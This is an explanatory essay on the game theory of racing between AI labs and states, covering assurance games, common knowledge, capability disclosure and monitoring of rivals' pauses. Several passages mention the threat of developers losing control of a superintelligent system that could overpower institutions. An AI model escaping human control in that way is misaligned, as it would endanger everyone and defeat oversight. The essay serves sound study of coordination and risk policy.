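# Common knowledge, information and racing between AI labs and states

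## Why would AI developers race if they would rather slow down together?

In an AI race, companies or states each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the most important states are the United States and China. Several people who run these projects say the technology could end in catastrophe, for instance if developers lose control of a system far more capable than they are. Some of them also say everyone would be better off going slower, yet development has continued.

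The staff, computing power and time that a developer uses to test a model, or to work out how to control it, can't also go into making the next model more capable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which moves resources away from reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets most of the benefit, while everyone bears the added risk.

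A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and gains little safety. In the model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. Under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 75.0 percent when labs race and 4.1 percent when they all keep to a common pace. Removing the contest for the prize closes over ninety percent of this kind of gap between racing and coordination. These percentages are not forecasts, but they illustrate how much the risk can depend on whether labs act together.

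### Equilibrium and common knowledge

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both are at either friend's favourite, neither gains by leaving. So there are two equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one the friends will end up in.

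The same two friends show why it matters what people know about each other. Suppose they always meet at one shop, and one morning the owner puts up a notice that it will be closed from noon. Each friend walks past alone and reads it. The closure is now mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it but may not know that the others do. She doesn't know that he saw the notice, and if she expects him to go to the shop, she will go too, because she would rather be with him outside a closed shop than drink coffee alone. He reasons the same way, so they both go, even though each knows the shop is closed.

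A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* gives essentially this definition. A phone call creates common knowledge between the people on it. Common knowledge matters whenever a person will act only if others act too. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* observes that an invitation to a protest works only if each person who hears it also knows that the others have heard it.

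### Two games that look alike

In the AI version of this example, two labs take the place of the friends, and each can stop or race. The numbers below are what one lab gets from each outcome. Only their order and rough spacing matter.

| Outcome for a lab | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs stop | 3 | 3 |
| It races while its rival stops | 2 | 4 |
| Both labs race | 1 | 1 |
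| It stops while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each party prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects the other to show restraint. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 3*p* from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so stopping is at least as good when *p* is at least 1/2. The lab will therefore stop if it thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of stopping, but race if it thinks the chance is 40 percent. As with the coffee shops, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both labs stop and one where both race, but here both labs are better off in the one where they stop.

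If the payoff for racing against a stopped rival rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When the rival stops with probability *p*, racing now has an expected payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from stopping. The lab therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do, and assurances about the rival don't change that. Both labs racing is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer that they had both stopped. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can get them to stop.

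The two games in the table are easy to confuse because in both, stopping alone is the worst thing a lab can do. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be right, but it applies equally to both games. They differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

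The same point weakens arguments that emphasize how terrible a race would be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for dangers ranging from nuclear instability to loss of control. The resulting game, shown in the right-hand column above, is still a prisoner's dilemma. Escaping it requires lowering the 4, the payoff for racing while the other side slows down. They later question that payoff too, doubting that the winner of a race would gain complete dominance over the losers.

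### Why willingness is not enough

Even in the assurance game, two labs that are both willing to stop can end up racing. Suppose labs A and B each know that the other has the payoffs in the left-hand column, so their willingness is mutual knowledge. Each will stop only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to stop. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B doubts A will stop, A can give B at most a 40 percent chance of stopping, so A races even if B has no such doubt. And if B can follow A's reasoning, B now has a good reason to doubt that A will stop.

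Doubts about higher-order beliefs can also cause a race. Lab A may be confident that lab B trusts it, yet worry that B doesn't realise A is confident. Common knowledge that both labs are willing to stop removes such doubts at every level, but racing and stopping both remain equilibria, because a lab that expects its rival to race should still race. The labs also need a shared expectation that they will actually stop, at the same time and with the same understanding of what stopping means.

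### What AI leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. This is almost exactly the question that distinguishes the two games. Hassabis answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange, and *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a Transformer news report from that week.

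Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a joint session with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that he would prefer a slower timeline. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he then argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". Amodei therefore seems to think that the two companies could resolve the problem between themselves, but that it would be much harder for the two countries to do so.

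Such remarks are limited evidence of a lab's payoffs. A lab with assurance payoffs would answer as Hassabis did, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to, since it gains even more from a rival's stopping (4 instead of 1) and loses nothing by sounding agreeable.

Six months later, in July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies expressed the same view in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of frontier AI development. John Schulman,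 chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Schulman's wording is apt, at least for his claim. Senior people at rival labs may have known for years that their counterparts were worried. Now each can see the others' names on one public page, and knows that the others can see them too. A signer no longer has to wonder whether colleagues at other labs would find the idea of coordination odd.

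Much else remains private. The signers asked for tools but promised nothing, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. They also disagree about what they want. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, while Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good and signed because having a plan is better than responding to a crisis in a panic. Readers of the page cannot infer that any particular company would stop if the others did, let alone that it would stay stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) records that by September Amodei had called outright for slowing capabilities and the heads of several other companies had voiced support, but support in principle does not show what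 a company would do if the others stopped.

### Which game is it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything, face a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is one of two equilibria. They reject the prisoner's dilemma, which Transformer and Axios both use to describe the labs, as a model of this race between states. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a rival that saw itself about to lose might attack first. The system would also have to improve so fast that its makers would probably struggle to control it, and whoever did control it could overpower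 their own country's institutions. They conclude that a state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, even when it could build it unopposed.

One of their examples shows how such a state could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Anything that pushed the 20 percent below 10, such as a decent inspection regime, would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman add that a state needs less confidence that its rival will stop as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. In the assurance game above, raising the payoff for both stopping from 3 to 10 lowers the required chance from 1/2 to 1/9. The argument is weakest in assuming that a state races only because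 it fears a rival will get superintelligence first. A state that also wants superintelligence for its own sake is harder to persuade to hold back.

Much depends on how dangerous the technology is. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model in which the first to build superintelligence either wins or loses control of it and ruins everyone. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of ruin is below 10 percent and an assurance game when it is above. Just above 10 percent, an agreement is possible but fragile. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a racer who puts the chance of ruin at 12 percent must be about 81 percent sure that its rival will stop before it is worth stopping too. If it puts the chance of ruin at 20 percent, it needs to be only 44 percent sure.

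People who think the risk is low see no dilemma, only ordinary competition that produces better products sooner. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fit this view when disaster is impossible, because two fast developers earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each. Over a whole race, two careful developers earn 59 each, and two fast ones earn 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so they do better by both being careful only if the risk is above about 13 percent. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing is the only equilibrium at low risk and pacing is the only one at high risk.

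Decision-makers act on the danger they perceive, and rivals may perceive it differently or stand to gain different amounts. Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. Abraham and colleagues, who treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries build coordination on "common knowledge of the global risks".

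Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as difficult as this theory suggests. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace 2026), published in April, she points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what prevents four such powerful people from agreeing to a mutual pause and working out how to police it. China's leader would have to join, but she wonders whether anyone has seriously tried to persuade him. It is a good question, and common knowledge should be easy to establish among five people. But chief executives depend on boards and investors who may not share their fears, and checking that a rival abroad has stopped is harder than agreeing to stop. Grace challenges others to show what the obstacle is, but she does not establish that there is none.

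### Four things a racer may know

A lab can have several kinds of knowledge about a rival, and they affect its decision in different ways. *Capability* is how advanced the rival is, and so how likely it is to win. The table above treats the labs as equally capable, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's early model of an AI race suggests that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. *Conduct* is what the rival is doing now, above all whether it has slowed or stopped. A lab that can observe this no longer has to guess *p*.

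*Danger* is how likely the technology is to cause a disaster, and how bad the disaster would be. It determines the payoffs, and therefore which game the developers are playing. *Trustworthiness* is whether a rival would stop if others did, and stay stopped even when it saw a chance to get ahead. A lab can know a lot about one of these factors and little about another. For example, Anthropic might know to the week how far ahead of OpenAI it is, but have no idea whether OpenAI would stop.

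## Does knowing how capable a rival is make the race more dangerous?

Knowing a rival's capability lets a lab be careful if it is far ahead, but gives it a reason to cut corners if the rival is right behind, so it isn't obvious whether this knowledge makes a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, examines the question with a short mathematical model. It was published as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. They conclude in the abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, but their formulas support only part of that conclusion.

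### The model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

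A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI first, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI first. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* reflects how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If *µ* is 0.1, a team can overtake any equally careful rival by giving up a tenth of full safety. If *µ* is 10, the weaker of two teams usually couldn't catch up even by dropping every precaution.

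Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. With no information, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own. With public information, every team's capability is common knowledge. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium in the teams' safety levels.

### How much safety each team chooses

With no information, every team has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. Suppose they all choose safety *s*, and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when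 *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this formula or either of the two below gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

With private information, a team can fit its precautions to its own strength. A team bears the risk it adds by cutting corners only if it wins, so a strong team, which will probably win, has more reason to be careful than a weak one. Balancing gain and cost as before, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which for two teams is *x*/(*e* + 1). At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. The stronger team still has the higher score, so it wins.

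With public information, the leader has to consider that the runner-up might cut safety to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just under *s* minus the lead, which is the gap in capability between them. Its payoff from winning would then be about *s* minus the lead, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which is the lead divided by *e*.

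Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3 to win. Winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it, and losing is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so it has nothing to gain from overtaking. If the two teams are level, the lead is zero and the winner takes no precautions.

### When public information is safer

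The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the risk rises with each increase in information, as the abstract suggests. But with an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, moving from private to public information lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that public information can be safer when both enmity and *µ* are low.

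With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is likely when even the strongest team is weak, because that team will have cut corners without knowing that its rivals were weaker still. With public information, where teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the size of the winner's lead, not on how capable the winner is. Two very capable teams that are nearly level will both abandon their precautions, while a weak team that is well ahead of an even weaker one can be careful.

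Lower enmity reduces the risk much more when capabilities are public. At a *µ* of 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent with public information, but only to 56 percent with private information. A runner-up that can see it is well behind, and doesn't much mind losing, has no reason to try to catch up. A weak team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether it is well behind. It also knows that other weak teams are cutting safety, which brings their scores closer together, so a small further cut would still move it past many of the rivals it might face.

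Making capability matter more has the opposite effect. For two teams, and when *µ* is at least *e* + 1, public information is riskier than private under the formulas when *µ* is above (*e*² + (*e* + 1)²)/(3*e*). This threshold is about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5 and about 2.2 at an enmity of 0.25. The difference is large when *µ* is far above the threshold. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, for example, the risk is about 5 percent with private information and 12 percent with public information. This is because, as *µ* grows, the chance that all the teams are weak shrinks faster than the chance that the top two are close.

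Each extra team adds to the danger when teams have no information or when information is public. With private information, extra teams add to the danger when *µ* is low but reduce it when *µ* is high, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

### Is the information a hazard?

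Armstrong and colleagues call their result an example of an information hazard, Bostrom's term in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information. In their model, a team's knowledge of its own capability is such a hazard because private information is never safer than no information. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to gamble. Ignorance doesn't guarantee safety, though. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the risk is 60 percent even when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities.

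It is also hard to see how anyone could bring about such ignorance. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A lab that tests its own models every week knows roughly how capable they are, and it can't forget the results. Labs and governments now choose mostly between private and public information, and which is safer in the model depends on *e* and *µ*.

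Of those two, *µ* depends largely on the technology, but people can change enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its prize to good causes. If the share is half, and every firm values those causes as highly as its own profits, losing is half as bad for a firm, which in effect halves enmity, for example from 1 to 0.5. The more firms dislike the causes, the less the pledge helps. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities, so public information need not undo it.

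### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its margin, but research is rarely so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; in print 2024) adds luck and otherwise keeps the same set-up, with two states competing. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and 95 percent when *m* is 6. In the limit as *m* grows, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

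Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state that cuts corners can no longer count on winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for no information and private information. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when luck plays no part than when luck alone decides the winner, but in their simulations the risk rises sharply over most of the range in between as luck matters less.

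Luck also changes whether public or private information is safer. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. This is because luck reduces the danger most in the races that public information makes most dangerous. In the 2013 model, two equally capable rivals drop all their precautions, because the tiniest cut in safety decides who wins. With luck, a tiny cut only slightly improves a rival's chance of winning. The payoffs in the later model imply that two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(*em*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. At an enmity of 0.9, this is 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.74 when *m* is 3. Under private information, the winner and loser tend to be further apart, so their choices change more slowly as luck increases.

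High decisiveness doesn't always make public information the riskier condition. With the values in that simulation, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent under both conditions, so the gap must close again as *m* grows without limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a threshold for *µ* in this limiting case, but it conflicts with the 2013 formulas. At an enmity of 1, public information would be riskier only when *µ* is above 3 according to the threshold, but the formulas make it riskier even when *µ* is 2.

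Applying this to AI requires knowing how decisive the race is, but nobody can measure *m* directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain the racers are about how development will proceed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one. By this standard, labs that expect fast and predictable progress are in a decisive race, or at least believe they are. That belief may be enough to make them cut corners, even if it is wrong.

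### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases, one for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap behind a capable leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as their example of private information and a large gap, which they associate with high risk. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its capabilities. But the case is better evidence about bluffing than about private information, because the Americans were badly mistaken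 about where they stood, whereas a state in the model knows its own capability and the correct probabilities for its rival's.

The paper's example of public information and a large gap is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build a bomb, but everyone knows how far behind the nuclear powers they would start, so racing would be futile. This may explain part of their restraint, but the treaty also offers help with civilian nuclear technology, and a country that raced would risk retaliation.

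The space race is an example of a race with public information and a small gap between rivals. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower made the programme urgent, and an American satellite was in orbit by the end of January. The public demonstration sped up a rival, as the model predicts when two states are close. The case is weaker evidence about danger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky overall than other technology races.

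South Africa's bomb is their example of private information and a small gap. The country secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals didn't start programmes in response. We can't tell whether they would have if they had known. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases and judged for themselves whether the risk in each was high or low, and what the states did in all four has other explanations.

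They conclude that governments should find ways to identify laggards with no real chance of winning and keep them from racing, for example by sharing technology with them. Publishing the gap between two rivals only when it is wide would still reveal narrow gaps, because racers who understood the policy would infer them from silence.

### A race with a single move

Both models compare cases in which all the racers have the same kind of knowledge. None of the three conditions covers a lab that has secretly learned a rival's capability while the rival knows nothing in return. Both models also take the information as given, although real labs choose what to publish and what to hide. A lab that is well ahead may want its rivals to know it.

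There is a little evidence on how people behave when they can see where they stand in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a two-person race over several rounds, and those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This fits the 2013 model, where the runner-up in a close race with public information takes fewer precautions than the leader. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them. And since everyone could see the state of the race, the experiment didn't test whether hiding it would have made people more careful.

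The most important limitation of these models is that each team chooses its level of safety only once. No team can slow down, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Knowing a rival's capability can therefore affect how hard a team competes, but it can't help teams reach an agreement or notice that someone has broken one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a while.

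Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their private knowledge secret when enmity or *µ* is high, but add in a footnote that such secrecy "can interfere with trust building" and so make agreements harder to reach. A lab that hides its progress to avoid provoking its rivals may also hide the information they would need before agreeing to slow down.

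## Does it help to see whether a rival has stopped?

A lab can know exactly how capable its rival's best model is without knowing whether the rival is now training a better one. Not knowing this makes no difference in the one-move models of the race, but it matters once racers can watch and respond to each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this question in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model of two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each firm advances at the same steady speed until it stops, and it can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, so a hazard of 1 means about a 63 percent chance of disaster within one time unit. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning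 from what they have built.

### When each firm sees the other stop at once

A firm whose equally advanced rival has just stopped can no longer be overtaken, so it only has to compare the hazard with the rate at which its profits would grow if it carried on. If profits would grow at a rate of 0.4 and the hazard is 0.3, it carries on. As the hazard rises or the gains shrink, it reaches a point where it would rather stop, and the race cannot go past that point.

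To see why, suppose both firms reach the ceiling still racing. Firm A knows that if it stops, firm B will see this immediately and, as the only firm left in the race, will stop too. At the ceiling, carrying on isn't worthwhile for A even if B stands still, which is the best A can hope for. So A stops and B follows. A is using backward induction, which means it works out what the last firm in the race would do and chooses accordingly. To do this, A has to know that B is rational. With three firms, the first to stop must also know that the second expects the third to follow, and each further firm adds another layer of knowledge about what others expect. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that the firms' rationality is common knowledge.

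In the assurance game, two labs that fully understood each other could still both race, because each had to choose without seeing the other's choice. Here a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, so racing past the ceiling is no longer an equilibrium.

The ceiling may still be dangerously high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard grows as the technology advances. Their formulas imply that the race ends at a hazard of 0.3 if the two firms always split the market evenly, and at a hazard between about 0.43 and 0.8 if a firm's share depends on its lead. Watching each other helps the firms stop together, but it doesn't remove the competition that pushes the hazard so high.

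### When the news arrives late

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and it remains exposed to disaster because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a constant hazard of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. The hazard exceeds the gain from progress, so each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 time units, and even then it is also an equilibrium for both firms to stop immediately.

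That is a very loose limit. With an average delay of 15, the rival would notice the stop before a disaster only one time in 16. A firm would still stop at those odds, because a future in which both have stopped is worth more than eight times as much to it as racing until disaster strikes.

With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, because it would gain a small lead before seeing that the other has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling for a while. Faster detection reduces this lead and the time they are expected to hold out for it.

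### When a rival might never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would follow. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A sane firm that thought the danger was negligible would behave the same way, so a firm can doubt that its rival would stop without thinking the rival irrational. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being the type that would stop.

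When trust between the firms is low, both race forever in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium, and neither firm ever stops in another. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, and the more two rational firms trust each other, the less likely they are to race forever.

The speed of detection shifts the boundaries between the zones, and this can make faster detection harmful. Suppose, in the same case as before, that each firm thinks its rival has only an 8.3 percent chance of being rational. A firm that stops when its rival never will does worse than if it had kept racing. Weighted by its probability, that loss is 0.40, where 1 is what the firm now earns in one time unit. The table compares this loss with two other quantities, calculated from the paper's formulas and weighted by the 8.3 percent chance that the rival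 is rational.

| Average delay before a firm sees a stop | Cost of waiting to see the rival stop | Gain from stopping first | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.12 | Rational firms stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Both race forever |
| 1/4 | 0.09 | 0.54 | One firm can stop first and the other follow |

Suppose the firms are meant to stop together today, but either could secretly carry on until it sees that the other has stopped. With a detection delay of 3, the loss from waiting (0.44) is greater than the gain (0.40), because waiting adds a long period of danger if the rival is rational. So each firm stops as planned. With a delay of 1, the loss from waiting is only 0.26, so each firm waits for the other. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, because the gain of 0.29 is also below 0.40, so with faster detection neither firm stops and disaster is certain.

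With a delay of 1/4, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile. In this example, stopping together fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3, and stopping one after the other becomes possible only below about 0.56. Stopping one after the other is also less reliable. The paper's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 56 percent with a delay of 1/4, and still 30 percent with instant detection.

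More trust would help more. If each firm thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of being rational, the limit would be about 10 percent even with a delay of 3. But better monitoring can't create this trust by itself, because a rational rival that is waiting to stop looks exactly like one that will never stop.

Firms need so little trust in this example because the technology is so dangerous. With instant detection, a firm would stop first if it gave its rival at least a 4.7 percent chance of being rational. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, that chance would have to be at least 13 percent.

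But greater danger doesn't always make firms more willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it. In that case, stopping only keeps the risk from growing, so a severe but constant risk gives firms no reason to stop. A higher background risk prolongs the race, because firms that may soon lose everything anyway have less to protect.

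Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stopping is permanent. This makes stopping first as risky as possible, since a firm can't rejoin the race if its rivals keep going. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues for a pause in which one lab stops first and resumes training if the others don't follow. That would limit what the lab could lose and so, presumably, how much it needs to trust the others. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that their ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat of resuming could make an earlier stop possible, or it could prolong the race.

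### How people respond to an unsafe rival

Real people may not reason like the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, provides some evidence on how they act when they can see a rival's choices. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. After each round, the players saw each other's choices. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

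Players typically earned one or two units in a round, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had always played unsafe, and half that for one who had played unsafe half the time.

The researchers had planned to test whether people played more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. About 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both treatments. People's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played either. In the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, 64 percent of choices were unsafe. That difference may partly reflect who took part, since 67 of the 97 players analysed in the 10 percent treatment came from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60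 percent treatment.

Danger's small effect isn't so surprising, because the rules rewarded a little cheating at every level of risk. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Even in the most dangerous treatment, one of them could raise their expected earnings to about 99 by playing a single unsafe round, which would win the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback.

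The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. In a roughly even race, a player who had just played safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing unsafe development next if the rival had just played unsafe. But another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, found odds only 1.3 times as high, and the effect was not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were already inclined to take risks.

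The link between falling behind and unsafe play depended on how the players had acted in the previous round. When both had played safe, being ahead was associated with safer play. Leaders who had just played unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again than players who were level.

If people do copy what they see, then making conduct visible could spread recklessness as well as restraint.

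### Slowing down together

The players in the experiment could change course in every round, and real labs can also slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months after *Racing to Ruin*, allows for this. In the model, each firm chooses any speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (as fast as possible) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which neither firm controls. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

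The paper focuses on two ways firms can behave. When they race, they always go at full speed. When they pace, they advance together at the speed of safety research, and a firm that is slightly ahead normally holds back until the other catches up.

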